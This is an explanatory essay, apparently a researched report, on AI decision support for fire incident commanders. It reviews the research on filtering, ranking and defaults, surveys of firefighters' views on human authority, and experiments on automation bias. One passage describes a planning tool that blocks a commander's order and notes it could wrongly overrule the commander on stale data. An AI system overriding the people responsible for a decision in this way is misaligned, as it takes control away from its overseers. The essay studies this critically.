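Filtering is the hardest kind of influence to notice, and commanders can't overrule it when they never see the message that was removed. Digital command platforms can combine voice, video and other incident information in one dashboard. FireRescue1 describes the dashboard as bringing the most important items to the top while AI filters out noise and a human stays in the loop. That should help a commander who is handling several radios. But someone has to decide what counts as noise, and a filter might reasonably have dropped the report of a spongy roof at the plastics factory fire, which turned out to be an important clue.

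Ranking is milder, because the lower items are still there. Motorola Solutions sells control rooms a system called Assist that gathers and prioritises information about a call, such as earlier incidents at the address or the words "heart attack". According to Computer Weekly's *Motorola Solutions looks to boost public safety with expanded Assist AI*, an emblem marks information the AI has selected so that the operator can verify it. This is sensible, but the emblem marks only what the software selected, so operators have to look for anything it passed over themselves.

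Ranked advice could have a particularly strong effect on fire commanders. They tend to take the first workable action without comparing it with others, so if a tool lists three actions, the ranking may determine which one they take. This is an inference from how commanders decide unaided, not from studies of commanders using such a tool.

A default takes effect unless someone changes it. If Rotterdam's planned AIDA module recommended one vehicle for a building fire, the dispatch screen could show the recommendation beside an empty box or open with one vehicle already selected. The dispatcher decides in both cases, but with the second design, sending two vehicles takes an extra action and, if the service reviews departures from the advice, perhaps an explanation.

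Software can also influence a commander's decisions by blocking an order. *Proactive Decision Support using Automated Planning* (2016) demonstrates a planning tool for fire commanders in two scripted scenarios. The tool identifies landmarks, which are conditions that every successful plan must meet at some point. For a small fire in a building, it alerts the commander that the plan needs either big or small fire engines. When the commander tries to dispatch big ones, the system blocks the order because too few are available. The commander can proceed after requesting more.

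The refusal is helpful if the engine count is correct, but if an engine has just come free and the record is out of date, the software has wrongly overruled the commander. The problem in the second scenario is harder to notice. When the fire is big, the tool adds a warning about a shortage of rescuers, because its model includes a need for rescuers only at big fires. At a small fire with someone trapped upstairs, the commander would get no such warning and might take that to mean there were enough rescuers.

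One response is for tools to stop making recommendations and instead give people information to weigh their own options, an approach the computer scientist Tim Miller calls *evaluative AI*. *The European Commitment to Human-Centered Technology* (2024) cites his argument that recommender systems, by comparison, may hamper a user's ability to decide. For the flashover warning, an evaluative tool might show the evidence for leaving beside the evidence for staying. That suits a decision that allows several minutes, such as whether to change strategy on a large fire, but a commander with five seconds could hardly read both columns.

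### Which obstacles to machine command remain?

*Conditions for Normative Decision Making at the Fire Ground* (Krasuski, 2015) gives five reasons why machines could not replace the incident commander. People perceive more than any set of sensors, find patterns in noise, and can apply general knowledge from other fields. They also have rules of thumb for problems too complex to compute. Finally, some choices, such as whom to treat first, raise legal and ethical questions.

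Krasuski, of Poland's Main School of Fire Service, then argues that this superiority is weakening. He points to ICRA, a research project whose data include building plans, gas and temperature readings, robot cameras, the positions of civilians' phones, and firefighters' breathing and heart signals. He also cites a 2009 paper by Gary Klein, who led the fireground interviews, and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who is far more sceptical of expert intuition. They agreed that intuition becomes reliable only where cues are regular and people get long practice with good feedback. Krasuski says this takes tens of thousands of hours of practice, but the most experienced commander in Warsaw had only 1,256 hours in command.

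The gap is striking, but it doesn't account for what officers learn before they command. Krasuski's point is stronger for rare fires, because officers see few of them even in a long career.

He proposes replacing intuition with a decision matrix. Each row is a possible state of the fire, each column is a decision, and each cell holds the outcome of that decision in that state. Given the probability of each state, software can pick the decision with the best expected outcome.

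For the flashover warning, the matrix has two states (flashover or none) and two decisions (stay or withdraw). Let *p* be the probability of flashover, *m* the harm if the crew stays and flashover occurs, and *c* the harm if it leaves needlessly. Staying has an expected harm of *pm*. Leaving has an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*c*, assuming the crew gets out safely. Withdrawing is therefore better when *p* is greater than *c*/(*c* + *m*).

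If being caught in a flashover is ten times as bad as abandoning a search unnecessarily, the crew should leave when the probability of flashover is above about 9 per cent. If it is three times as bad, the threshold is 25 per cent. In the earlier calculation, about 23 per cent of warnings were correct, so a crew that received one should leave under the first valuation but stay under the second. Sensors can help estimate *p*, but they can't supply *c* or *m*.

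Krasuski writes that the research may even make it possible to eliminate the human from the decision, but ICRA itself used the matrix to present information to the commander, which is augmentation. He doesn't report a contest between commanders and machines. Evidence from 2026 gives a better idea of how far his five obstacles still apply.

Perception is still a serious problem. The transcription tool that Google built for wildfire radio gets more than a fifth of the words wrong on poor audio. *SeaAlert* (2026) reports a similar problem at sea, with average speech recognition error rates of about 30 per cent on synthetic distress calls with medium noise and 36 per cent with heavy noise. Results from synthetic calls are weak evidence about any particular fire radio, but they suggest that the difficulty is not limited to one tool.

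**Pattern recognition** has improved for narrow tasks but is uneven when a general model has to understand a whole fire. *FireWorldBench* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on questions about fires, most of them simulated, using sensor records or images. The best off-the-shelf model averaged 55 out of 100 on sensor records, with partial credit for incomplete answers. It scored 67 on forecasting what would happen next and 48 on predicting the effects of an intervention, such as changing the ventilation. Commanders need to predict those effects before they order a crew to open a door. The test did not include the strongest models of 2026, and additional training on fires improved results substantially, so these scores are not an upper limit.

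Machines have gained most in general knowledge, since current language models cover far more subjects than any officer. They still need access to the relevant records. Zhao, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *AI4Fire*, asked six leading models 156 questions about a database of 2.3 million wildfires. None got more than 16 per cent right from memory, but all got at least 88 per cent right when they could search the database. A commander could benefit from such searches now, provided that somebody has recorded the fact they need.

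Complexity has become less of a barrier in one respect. Detailed fire simulations were too slow to run during an incident, but models such as P-Flash use simulations run beforehand. This approach leads to failures like P-Flash's in the bedroom fires.

Krasuski also claimed that machines are already faster and more accurate than people at working out resources. Zhao and colleagues' results give little support for this. They tested language models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on predicting how many personnel a wildfire would have the next day. Repeating today's number gave an average error of 14.6 per cent of the fire's usual staffing, and no model beat that. When the researchers supplied similar earlier fires, two of the models mostly copied the median of those fires and did worse. The models received no worked examples and the researchers did not ask for extended reasoning, so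 a purpose-built system might do better, though a conventional trained model only matched the accuracy of repeating today's number. The target was also the number of people officials reported, which isn't necessarily the number the fire needed.

All of this concerns wildfires. Zhao and colleagues found no usable public test set for building fires, where the commander's decision about crews inside is most urgent. Without one, a fire service cannot independently compare the assistants that vendors offer for such fires.

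The legal and ethical obstacle has changed least, because better sensors and faster models don't remove it. Software can apply a triage rule or a withdrawal threshold consistently, perhaps more consistently than a tired officer. But people have to choose the rule and decide how much risk to a crew is acceptable for the chance of saving someone. If they make those choices months before the fire, whoever configured the system has made part of the commander's decision.

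## Why should the final decision stay with a human?

In interviews and focus groups in the United States and the Netherlands, fire personnel generally wanted a person to make the final decision at an emergency. Many had little or no experience with AI in command work, so they were mostly describing what they expected. Some of their reasons apply to every decision at a fire, and others to only a few.

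### What Philadelphia firefighters said

Richio (2024), in *Exploring the Integration of AI Decision Support in the Philadelphia Fire Department*, reports interviews with 12 members of the department, who held a range of ranks and had served for nearly 14 years on average. The answers fall into seven themes:

1. The department's culture resists new technology, so winning members over will be hard.
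2. Better information and situation awareness are the main attractions of AI.
3. The department should start slowly and show that the tools are useful.
4. People should keep the authority to decide.
5. Firefighters have good reason to fear complacency.
6. Members will need a lot of training and a gradual introduction.
7. Officers must keep up their own skills.

The participants wanted information that AI might provide. One said making decisions with limited information was the most serious challenge of the job. Others asked for data on building stability, crew locations and hazards, and one thought such data could help a commander judge whether to commit crews to an interior attack.

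Richio reports that most participants wanted the final decision to stay with the incident commander, but doesn't say how many. Asked who is responsible for the final decision if AI information is available, one participant said it was the incident commander, "with or without AI". Another described AI as one more tool and said "the decision is still mine". Both remarks concern whose decision it is, not whether the commander would decide better than a machine.

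More than 60 per cent of participants worried about depending too much on AI. One feared that officers would stop assessing the scene for themselves, and another that they would know which buttons to press but not how the software had reached its answer. Another said officers now get less experience because there are fewer fires than in earlier generations, and hoped AI could help make up for it. But officers who have seen few fires, who would gain the most from a good tool, are also the least likely to notice when it is wrong.

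Richio belongs to the department and knew most of the participants, who may have given the answers they thought a colleague expected. Richio also states in the study's introduction that AI should support firefighters and not replace them, so the finding on authority matches the study's starting view. Richio reports that 82 per cent of respondents stressed better information, but no whole number out of 12 gives 82 per cent. Nine out of 11 would, so perhaps one person did not answer. The interviews are useful for the reasons people gave, but not for estimating how many firefighters share them.

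### Rotterdam staff and the smaller response

The Dutch evidence is more specific, because the participants discussed a system their own region was developing. Mioch and colleagues held ten focus groups on AIDA, which would summarise video and advise on what to send to an incident. The 40 participants included 17 incident commanders and 19 dispatchers. In each session, the researchers explained how AI works, presented a scenario and asked participants to name good and bad effects on the people involved.

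Participants expected the system to give them a better overview of the incident, but they also worried about losing the autonomy to decide and act as they thought best. One said the system might be better than they were and impossible for them to understand. In that case, a commander could keep the formal right to decide but have no good grounds for disagreeing with the system. Others feared they would forget how to manage without the system and then have to do so when it failed.

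AIDA also affected how people saw their own work, which Mioch and colleagues call identity. Some liked the idea that the dispatcher would have more time for the main job. Others thought the new officer handling the data would talk directly to the commander and leave the dispatcher out. This is a reasonable concern about jobs and morale, but a weak argument for human authority, because keeping jobs interesting is not the purpose of a fire service.

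Participants were reluctant to send fewer resources on a machine's advice. One felt anxious about "scaling down based on technology". Another said that even a sound explanation might not overcome the feeling that sending less was wrong. Participants also felt a strong social responsibility to help, which conflicted with sending less. Dispatchers now assume the caller is right until proven otherwise, and one participant asked what to do if the caller reports a raging fire and the system advises a smaller response.

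These reactions are partly emotional, but sending too little is harder to correct than sending too much. Always sending too much also does harm when the extra crew is needed elsewhere, and that harm is easy to overlook because it falls on a different caller.

Participants raised accountability when discussing both parts of AIDA. One said that if they scaled down and the fire proved serious, "then it's my fault". Participants also expected blame if nobody acted on information the system had supplied.

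The findings are preliminary. The researchers wrote the scenarios to bring out conflicts between values, so the number of worries raised does not indicate how common they are. It is also unclear which of the published quotations came from commanders. *Values for Responsible AI-Based Decision-Aid for Fire Services*, a later summary of the same sessions by Mioch, Aldewereld and colleagues, still describes the analysis as unfinished.

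An earlier round of three focus groups had only 11 participants, five of them commanders. Mioch, Aldewereld and Neerincx report in *Empirical Investigation of Values Affected by AI Systems for Fire Services* that no participant named a positive effect of AI on autonomy. But they expected AI to make commanders, crews and the public safer by allowing earlier and better-informed decisions. The participants evidently saw a trade-off between safety and control, and did not assume that keeping control would always be safer. They also doubted that anyone would have time to check a system's information before acting on it.

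### Chiefs who use AI and chiefs who do not

Using AI seems to make fire service leaders more favourable to it, though they still want people in charge. For *Intelligent Response*, Vega (2024) interviewed eight senior leaders from Texas city services that already used AI platforms to follow incidents. Most said the platforms had made their decisions faster or better informed. One reported that software had largely automated the resource allocation plan, the kind of task that made Rotterdam staff uneasy. Another said the aim was "not to replace but to augment" traditional methods, and wanted people to keep checking AI predictions that affect life-or-death decisions in emergency medical care.

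Vega acknowledges that these leaders had reason to speak well of systems their own organisations had adopted. The study contains no measurements from before and after the systems were introduced, so it shows that the leaders were satisfied but not that their decisions improved.

For *The Potential for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Technologies*, Chandler (2024) spoke to 11 chief-level officers from American departments with between eight and 450 members. None claimed to know much about AI, and six could not name any AI product sold to fire services. One feared that younger firefighters would get used to asking a computer and then be unable to make a split-second decision without it. Another would not risk someone's life on a system that might glitch. Chandler counted four who saw an ethical problem with AI in the fire service, five who did not and two who were unsure. The officers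 talked mostly about medical calls, fire prevention and training, so their answers are limited evidence about command.

All these studies date from the first half of 2024. In January of that year, Preet Bassi, the head of CPSE, also said she doubted AI would ever replace human decision makers on the fireground, according to the NFPA podcast *Artificial Intelligence and the Fire Service* (2024).

Newer evidence points the same way but is less direct. The CPSE survey of July 2025 found more caution about AI in operations than in office work, but its published list of topics does not include who should have the final say. In its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transparency Statement* (2026), Australia's Queensland Fire Department promises a "human-centric approach" in which AI supports better decisions. This official commitment may not reflect its commanders' views.

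*Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (Yamazoe and Yamaguchi, 2026) surveyed 34 fire personnel at one station in Himeji, Japan. They trusted a self-driving ambulance less, and were less willing to ride in it, on an emergency run than on a routine journey. Asked to comment, ten mentioned the complexity of emergency driving or the need for human judgement. If the same holds for command, people who trust a tool in the office or on routine calls may trust it less at a serious fire.

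### Facts that no sensor records

Philadelphia firefighters and Rotterdam staff both argued that people at the scene learn facts that are missing from the data. A house may be safe as designed, but its occupants may have altered it or filled it with furniture. A neighbour may tell the first officer that somebody sleeps in the loft.

Such a fact can reverse the right decision even if the machine's forecast is perfect. Suppose a tool correctly puts the chance of flashover in the next minute at 15 per cent. If being caught in a flashover is ten times as bad as abandoning a search needlessly, the threshold for leaving is about 9 per cent, as before, so the crew should leave. Then a searcher hears a child. The temperatures and the forecast stay the same, but abandoning the search needlessly is now, say, four times as bad as it was. The threshold rises to 4/(4 + 10), or about 29 per cent, so the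 crew should stay. These weights are invented for illustration.

However, the commander's advantage is smaller than it looks. A commander in the street learns most such facts by radio, and software could in principle take the same messages into account, such as a searcher's report of a child. A detector behind a closed door may also register heat that nobody outside can feel, leaving the commander without the decisive fact.

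This is a reason for a human to decide whenever an unrecorded fact could plausibly change the answer, as it could in most decisions about crews inside a building. It is a weak reason for human control of a timer or a low-air alarm. The reason will also become weaker in general if sensors and transcription improve.

### Weighing one life against another

The weights in the example above are moral judgements about how much danger to a crew is acceptable for the chance of saving someone, and better sensors would not settle them. A system that recommends staying or leaving contains such weights even if nobody has written them down.

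One of Chandler's participants made this point about pain relief. A patient is still in pain after a paramedic has given a dose of fentanyl, but giving more would mean opening another vial. The participant suspected that a system advising on the dose would somewhere include a limit on what the extra relief was worth. The equivalent at a fire would be a figure for how many needless withdrawals one firefighter's life is worth, and a commander might follow it without ever seeing it.

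This is a strong reason for people to choose the weights, but not necessarily for the commander to choose them during the fire. A fire service could set them in advance, when it has time to consult crews, unions and the public. The same weights would then apply to rescues in rich and poor districts, whether on a quiet afternoon or at the end of a night shift, which is a consistency that an individual commander under pressure cannot promise.

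The drawback of a rule is that whoever writes it has to foresee the cases it will cover. They may have thought about one trapped adult but not about a crew that has found one child and can hear another. Somebody then has to decide whether the rule still makes sense. Commanders also pursue aims that an optimising system may leave out. Participants in the earlier Dutch study noted that the best team by some objective measure may be the wrong one to send, because firefighters also need to learn.

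Some people would object to a machine's decision even if it weighed the considerations correctly. On this view, whoever orders a firefighter into danger should be able to understand what death means to that firefighter and their family. Software can't understand this, so it would wrong the firefighter by giving the order, however good its forecast. If that is correct, people must make every decision that knowingly puts a life at risk.

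But firefighters also have an interest in survival. If a machine would lose fewer crews, many firefighters might prefer its orders to those of a commander who understood the danger better but judged it less accurately. The objection is strongest when human and machine perform about equally well, and it becomes harder to defend as the machine's advantage grows.

### Whose order would a crew follow?

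Command works only if crews act on orders promptly. Firefighters may trust a commander because they have worked together, because the commander has done the same job, or because they know the commander will have to face them afterwards. None of these reasons applies to a machine, and if crews doubt its orders, they may hesitate or start deciding for themselves.

The interviews suggest that doubt is likely. More than 70 per cent of Richio's participants described resistance to technology in their department, and some warned that rushing AI would quickly destroy trust. The earlier Dutch groups said that firefighters distrust the collection of data about them because they fear someone will later use it to prove poor performance without considering why they departed from protocol. A crew that regards the sensors as surveillance is unlikely to welcome orders based on their data.

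None of these studies tested whether a crew would obey a machine, and firefighters already act on a low-air alarm without asking who set it off. Trust can also change with experience. Some of Vega's leaders described older staff who found the change hard and younger staff who were eager.

Crews probably need less trust in a machine to follow its order to leave than its order to enter. If it wrongly tells them to withdraw, they lose time and may miss a rescue but are usually safer, whereas they may die if it wrongly sends them in. Crews' trust is therefore a reason, at least for now, to leave decisions about entering or staying inside to humans. It is a weaker reason for human authority over withdrawal, and hardly any reason for human control of tasks that crews never see, such as checking how many engines are free.

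### Someone has to answer

After a death, the family, the crew and the public will want to know why the commander gave the order. Participants in the earlier Dutch study said it was very important to be able to explain their decisions after an operation, and that they should still be able to do so when using AI. A machine can record its calculation, but it can't be held accountable as a commander can, because it can't apologise, be demoted or feel ashamed.

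This consideration applies to every decision, because any order at a fire may need explaining. Fairness also seems to require that the person who answers for an order had the power to decide on it. For example, a commander could fairly object to being blamed for a withdrawal that software ordered.

A person can answer for a decision without making it individually. A chief can answer for a preset dispatch rule and explain why the service adopted it, even though software applies the rule to each call. If a flashover alarm ordered crews out automatically, the chief who approved it could answer for it in the same way. Accountability does require that someone answer for every decision. Giving the commander final authority is one way to ensure this, and it has the advantage that everyone at the scene knows who the commander is.

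The Himeji survey shows how readily people blame whoever is present. Yamazoe and Yamaguchi told respondents that the ambulance would drive itself and that the crew would not have to touch the wheel or pedals. For a crash on a routine journey, 21 of the 34 still held the crew primarily responsible, while eight chose the driving system or its manufacturer. For a crash on an emergency run, the figures were 19 and nine. The 18 people who chose the crew both times assigned the crew about 85 per cent of the responsibility.

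The respondents described their own view of operational responsibility, not legal liability, and one station cannot represent the profession. Still, their answers are a reason to be careful with the phrase "with or without AI", because firefighters may keep holding the commander responsible even when the software makes most of the real choices. One respondent in Himeji saw this risk and ruled out using such a vehicle while drivers could be blamed for what it did.

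### The case for letting the machine decide

Human authority is a disadvantage whenever the human's judgment is worse than the AI's, and commanders do make serious mistakes. Richio cites research in which people under acute stress made hasty, unsystematic decisions and overlooked some options. Richio also notes that the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), which investigates firefighter deaths in the United States, still lists "lack of command and control" as a leading factor.

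If commanders have the final say, some will also ignore good warnings, just as they can fail to use technology that would have helped. Chandler, again citing NIOSH, gives two fatal American fires as examples. Thermal imagers were available at Worcester in 1999, and a system for tracking crews was available at Charleston in 2007, but firefighters used the equipment too little or not at all.

Experience may not protect commanders as well as it used to. They decide quickly by recognising situations they have met before, but the Philadelphia participant observed that officers now meet fewer fires. A model, by contrast, can train on more than 100,000 simulated fires and combine the readings from every room at once. It doesn't get tired, frightened or so absorbed in a rescue that it stops monitoring the temperature.

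An AI tool could well become faster and more accurate than any commander at answering a narrow question, such as whether a room will flash over within a minute. The commander's veto could then make the result worse. Suppose the tool is right 85 times in 100 and the commander overrules it 20 times. If eight of those vetoes correct a mistake and 12 replace a right answer with a wrong one, the two together are right only 81 times. If 12 correct a mistake and eight introduce one, they are right 89 times. When both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, a veto helps only if the commander is right in more than half of the cases where the two disagree.

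The veto may also be a formality. In Firehouse, Kevin Sofen, who helps fire departments introduce new technology, describes a department where AI ticked the boxes for breathing difficulty on patient records before anyone had reached the patient. Medics began to accept the entries because it saved time, and after six months the medical director noticed that the records had become less accurate. The story is second-hand and concerns paperwork, but it illustrates the complacency that Philadelphia firefighters feared. If commanders came to approve AI advice in the same way, waiting for their decision would cause delay without adding human judgement.

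Together, these points make a serious moral case against leaving the final decision to a human. If a machine's order would have saved a firefighter, it is hard to justify the principle of human command to the family.

The evidence for this case is weaker than the argument. NIOSH investigates fires at which someone died, so its reports can't show how often the same kind of command works well. "Lack of command and control" may also mean nobody was properly in charge, which is a reason to strengthen command but not necessarily to automate it. The research on stress is hard to apply to experienced officers, who seldom compare options.

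None of the work described so far has shown a machine outperforming commanders on a whole decision about a crew. P-Flash predicted flashovers well in simulation but missed most of them in real bedroom fires. A faulty model would also repeat its mistake at every fire where a service used it, while a commander who misreads closed bedrooms endangers crews only at that commander's own fires.

### Which decisions need a human?

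Of all these reasons, only accountability applies to every decision. It requires a person to answer for the decision, but that person need not make it on the spot. The moral objection to machines ordering people into danger applies to every decision known to risk a life. Unrecorded facts, moral weights and crews' trust matter greatly in some decisions and hardly at all in others.

| Decision | What favours a human | Could a machine act first? |
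|---|---|---|
| Sending a crew in | Moral weights, unrecorded facts, trust | No |
| Keeping a crew inside despite a warning | Moral weights, unrecorded facts, trust | No |
| Withdrawing a crew | Unrecorded facts, a possible rescue | Perhaps, with accurate warnings and few false alarms |
| Sending fewer vehicles than the standard | Unrecorded facts, a slow remedy for mistakes | No, but it could advise |
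| Sending extra vehicles | Needs elsewhere in the area | Yes, if a person can send them back |
| Warning that air is low | Very little | Yes, as alarms already do |

Firehouse recommends that departments write down which decisions AI must never make alone, and suggests life safety, deployment and discipline as candidates. Life safety and deployment are probably too broad, because they cover low-air alarms and sending an extra engine, which don't need a commander's approval beforehand, as well as sending a crew in, which does.

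Withdrawal is the hardest case. If warnings prove accurate at real fires, the argument for an automatic withdrawal signal could become strong when seconds matter and nobody is known to be trapped. But if the signal comes just after a crew has found someone, that person may die because the crew withdraws. A service could limit automatic orders to the first situation, but the system would need information about which situation applied, and the firefighter best placed to provide it would be busy with the rescue.

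## Does AI support help commanders decide?

The most direct evidence comes from an Austrian experiment with 63 serving incident commanders, reported in *Integrating Firefighters' Individual Physical State in Enhanced Automated Respiratory Protection Monitoring* (Koenczoel, Huber and colleagues, 2026). Some of the commanders used a new aid for monitoring a crew's air supply at a simulated fire. The aid lowered their cognitive load, the mental effort a task demands at a given moment, when the crew completed a rescue without trouble, but raised it when the crew called a Mayday.

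### The Austrian air-monitoring experiment

Austrian fire services commonly use a control board to track crews in breathing apparatus. It shows how long each crew has been inside and each firefighter's cylinder pressure, from which the commander estimates their remaining time. Koenczoel and colleagues built an extended, automated version that also showed physical strain, on a scale that filled up and turned from green to red. A firefighter under heavy strain is likely to use air faster, so the display could prompt the commander to call the crew before anyone inside reported a problem.

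The researchers randomly assigned each commander to the manual or the extended board, and to one of two versions of a basement fire in virtual reality. When the commander arrived, a resident reported someone missing. In the medium-complexity version, the crew went in and rescued the missing person. In the high-complexity version, the crew called a Mayday and then lost contact, and the commander had to keep running the incident until the crew got itself out.

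Afterwards, the commanders rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire with six scales from 0 to 100, including mental demand, time pressure and frustration. Among the 60 who gave complete answers, the average score was 38.5 in the medium-complexity incident and 46.9 in the Mayday incident.

The aid lowered load in one incident and raised it in the other, so it made no difference overall. This interaction was statistically significant (F(1, 56) = 5.69, p = .02). If the aid's effect did not depend on the incident, a result at least this strong would occur by chance about one time in 50. The interaction accounts for about 9 per cent of the variation in load. Commanders with the manual board reported similar loads in both incidents, so nearly all the extra load in the Mayday incident came from those with the extended board.

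Several explanations are plausible. A commander handling a Mayday already has a lot to take in, and the strain display adds to it. The meaning of the display may matter more than the amount of information, since a strain reading is harder to set aside when that firefighter may be dying. The commanders were also using the extended board for the first time, after reading written instructions, and practice might have made it easier. The experiment can't separate these explanations, partly because the extended board both automated the monitoring and added new information. Koenczoel and colleagues suspect that the aid would still lower load at a complex fire where the crew had no accident, but they did not test this.

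The strain readings were also simulated. At a real fire, they would come from an electrocardiogram, which records the heart's electrical activity, and a loose sensor could make a struggling firefighter appear calm. The test did not depend on an AI model predicting anything correctly, so the results are evidence about adding a display to a commander's work, not about the quality of AI.

Most importantly, the researchers have reported only cognitive load, not whether the commanders made better decisions. Lower load may free a commander to think, but it could also mean that the commander has stopped checking. Higher load during a Mayday could mean confusion or harder work on the right problem. Koenczoel and colleagues suggest that the aid might improve performance even where it raises load, and propose measuring reaction times.

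### Trials that measured accuracy

An older group of studies measured whether fire commanders chose correctly, though with simpler tools than today's. In *Can reduced processing decision support interfaces improve the decision-making*, Perry, Wiggins and colleagues (2012) asked experienced and less-experienced commanders to choose the best entry point for extracting a victim from a simulated burning building. The study used three computer interfaces that differed in how much information a person had to process to decide.

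With the simpler interfaces, the less-experienced commanders searched for information much as the experienced ones did, but their decisions were no more accurate. The experienced commanders did better with every interface. In an earlier paper from the same work, *Reduced processing decision support for competent firefighters*, Perry, Wiggins and colleagues (2009) found that the simpler approach made decisions faster, but the less-experienced commanders were still far less accurate than the experienced ones.

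The likely reason is that the experienced commanders were looking at more relevant features of the fire. A tidy screen makes information about the building easier to read, but it doesn't show a new officer which facts should decide the entry point. Perry's 2010 doctoral thesis, *A reduced processing approach to decision support*, reports that accuracy improved only when the system pre-selected the information and users had received feedback in training. *The application of reduced-processing decision support systems*, a follow-up with novices, starts from the same problem, which is that inexperienced people tend to concentrate on less critical information.

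Narrowing what a person has to consider also seems to help outside the fire service. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025), people playing a game about stopping a forest fire from spreading across a grid did better when AI limited their choice of actions. The game has fixed rules and a score, so researchers can check in simulation how far to narrow the choices before anyone plays. Designers of command tools have no such check, and leaving out a crucial fact at an unusual fire could be worse than showing too much.

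Expert commanders may want less information. Drews, Siebeneck and Cova (2015) asked wildfire commanders to recommend how to protect the public in simulated incidents, with no time limit. The more expert commanders looked up less information, and their recommendations were no worse. A tool that supplies more data may therefore suit neither group, because experts don't need it and newer officers may not know which parts to use.

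Even help from a colleague can hinder a commander. In *Unified command?* (Wolbers, 2024), 112 Dutch fire commanders watched five videos of a growing warehouse fire and answered 75 true-or-false questions about what was happening, what it meant and what might come next. Forty-four of them worked alone. The rest worked in pairs. Half of the pairs could talk only after each video, and the other half could talk throughout.

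| How the commanders worked | Overall awareness (median) | Comprehension (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 73.3 | 75.3 |
| Talking after each video | 69.6 | 76.6 |
| Talking throughout | 67.0 | 69.8 |

The pairs who talked throughout did worst on both measures. Wolbers calls the findings preliminary, and the reported significance levels do not match the test statistics, so some caution is sensible. The commanders also sat at home and could not go and look for information. No AI was involved, but an assistant that keeps talking to a commander could plausibly distract them in the same way as a talkative colleague. Periodic summaries might do less harm, since the pairs who talked only between videos understood the situation about as well as those who worked alone.

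In *Decision-Making in Emergency Response Organisations*, a companion paper from the Austrian project, Kern, Hüttenbrenner and colleagues (2026) argue that services have made little use of decision support at the tactical level because designers assume that commanders compare options step by step. They warn that presenting a lot of raw data without helping people interpret it may increase their load instead of improving decisions. Their example is the 2013 fire at a fertiliser depot in West, Texas. The crews began a conventional attack, unaware of how quickly the stored ammonium nitrate could explode, and several firefighters died. A temperature reading would have been little use without an explanation of what it meant for ammonium nitrate.

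### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

Once a tool does interpret the situation, a commander can go wrong in two opposite ways. One is automation bias, or checking a machine too little. It can lead to an error of commission, such as sending a crew to the wrong floor because the command board shows the fire there, or an error of omission, such as waiting for an alarm before pulling a crew out of a room that is about to flash over.

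The opposite is algorithm aversion, rejecting a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement even when the machine is more reliable. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By its account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, did not accept this.

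Kahn and colleagues tested both tendencies with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education, who had taken the same test in 2022. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify each pictured aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, they then received advice, supposedly from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was sometimes wrong. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in training.

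The researchers measured errors in the easier rounds, where people could check the advice against a guide. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of rounds, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. These are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right. When the researchers counted only the rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as practice scores, they estimated 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

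Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds and the public in 45.1 per cent. They conclude that both groups were much more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. These figures are probably too high, because they seem to include rounds in which the person had already answered correctly and the AI agreed, where keeping the answer is not aversion to advice. The number of rounds in the analysis is about what one would expect if it included every easier round with AI advice. The researchers acknowledge that people may keep their first answer out of confidence rather than distrust.

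The cadets took account of how well tested the adviser was, which is the more encouraging result for fire services. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was well tested and 4.6 per cent when it was still in training. It made little difference to them whether the adviser was a human or an AI. The public changed their answers about equally often whatever they heard about testing. It would be similarly sensible for a commander to rely more on P-Flash in kitchens than in closed bedrooms.

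This is weak evidence about fire commanders. The cadets were in their early twenties and had little command experience, and a wrong answer about a picture had no consequences. They could also compare the aircraft with a guide, whereas a commander in the street can't look into a burning room to check a forecast. The cadets may have done better because of their training, their greater knowledge of AI or the sort of people West Point admits, and the study can't separate these explanations. It also didn't test errors of omission, which matter a great deal for an alarm that may fail to sound.

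### Information or a recommendation

Trauma doctors are a closer match to fire commanders because they are also experts who have to act quickly on incomplete information. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, tested 35 surgeons, physicians and other providers from six American health systems. Each worked through 12 simulated cases of injured children, adapted from real ones, and decided whether the child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. A recorded voice described the case for about a minute and a half, and the provider then had 30 seconds to finish answering.

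In some cases, the provider had no AI support. In others, a display summarised the patient's condition as details came in and highlighted anything abnormal. In a third group, the display also gave a recommendation once the recording ended. The AI was simulated, so the researchers could control its accuracy, and they made a quarter of the recommendations wrong.

The study produced 816 decisions. With both information and recommendations, the odds of a correct decision were 1.80 times the odds without support (95 per cent confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). With information alone, they were 1.26 times as high, but the interval of 0.79 to 1.98 is compatible with no benefit. The difference between the two kinds of support was also not statistically significant, so the results do not establish that recommendations are better than information. Neither kind of support made the providers slower.

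The timing also makes it hard to credit the recommendations with all of the improvement. Without AI, providers were right about 56 per cent of the time. In the cases with recommendations, they were right 64 per cent of the time on answers they chose before the recommendation appeared and didn't change. Some of that difference may come from the information display, differences between cases or chance.

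Many providers made up their minds before the advice arrived. In 103 of the 306 decisions for which the system was due to give a correct recommendation, they answered and moved on before seeing it. In another 66, they had already chosen a wrong answer when the correct recommendation appeared, and they changed it in only 15. They also rarely switched to a wrong answer on bad advice, abandoning only two of the 31 right answers that a wrong recommendation contradicted.

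So these experts were more likely to ignore useful advice than to obey bad advice. Twelve of the 35 said they had ignored the recommendations altogether, some because nobody had told them how the system was trained. Others found the AI's disagreement useful because it made them stop and think. Some also worried about the legal consequences of going against the AI.

The same pattern is likely at fires, because commanders also settle on an action early. A recommendation that arrives after the crew has gone in may have little effect, but an earlier one would have to rely on less information. Mastrianni and colleagues cite experiments in which people short of time were less likely to depart from their starting point, whether that was the AI's prediction or their own first answer. An early recommendation could therefore have more influence, whether it is right or wrong.

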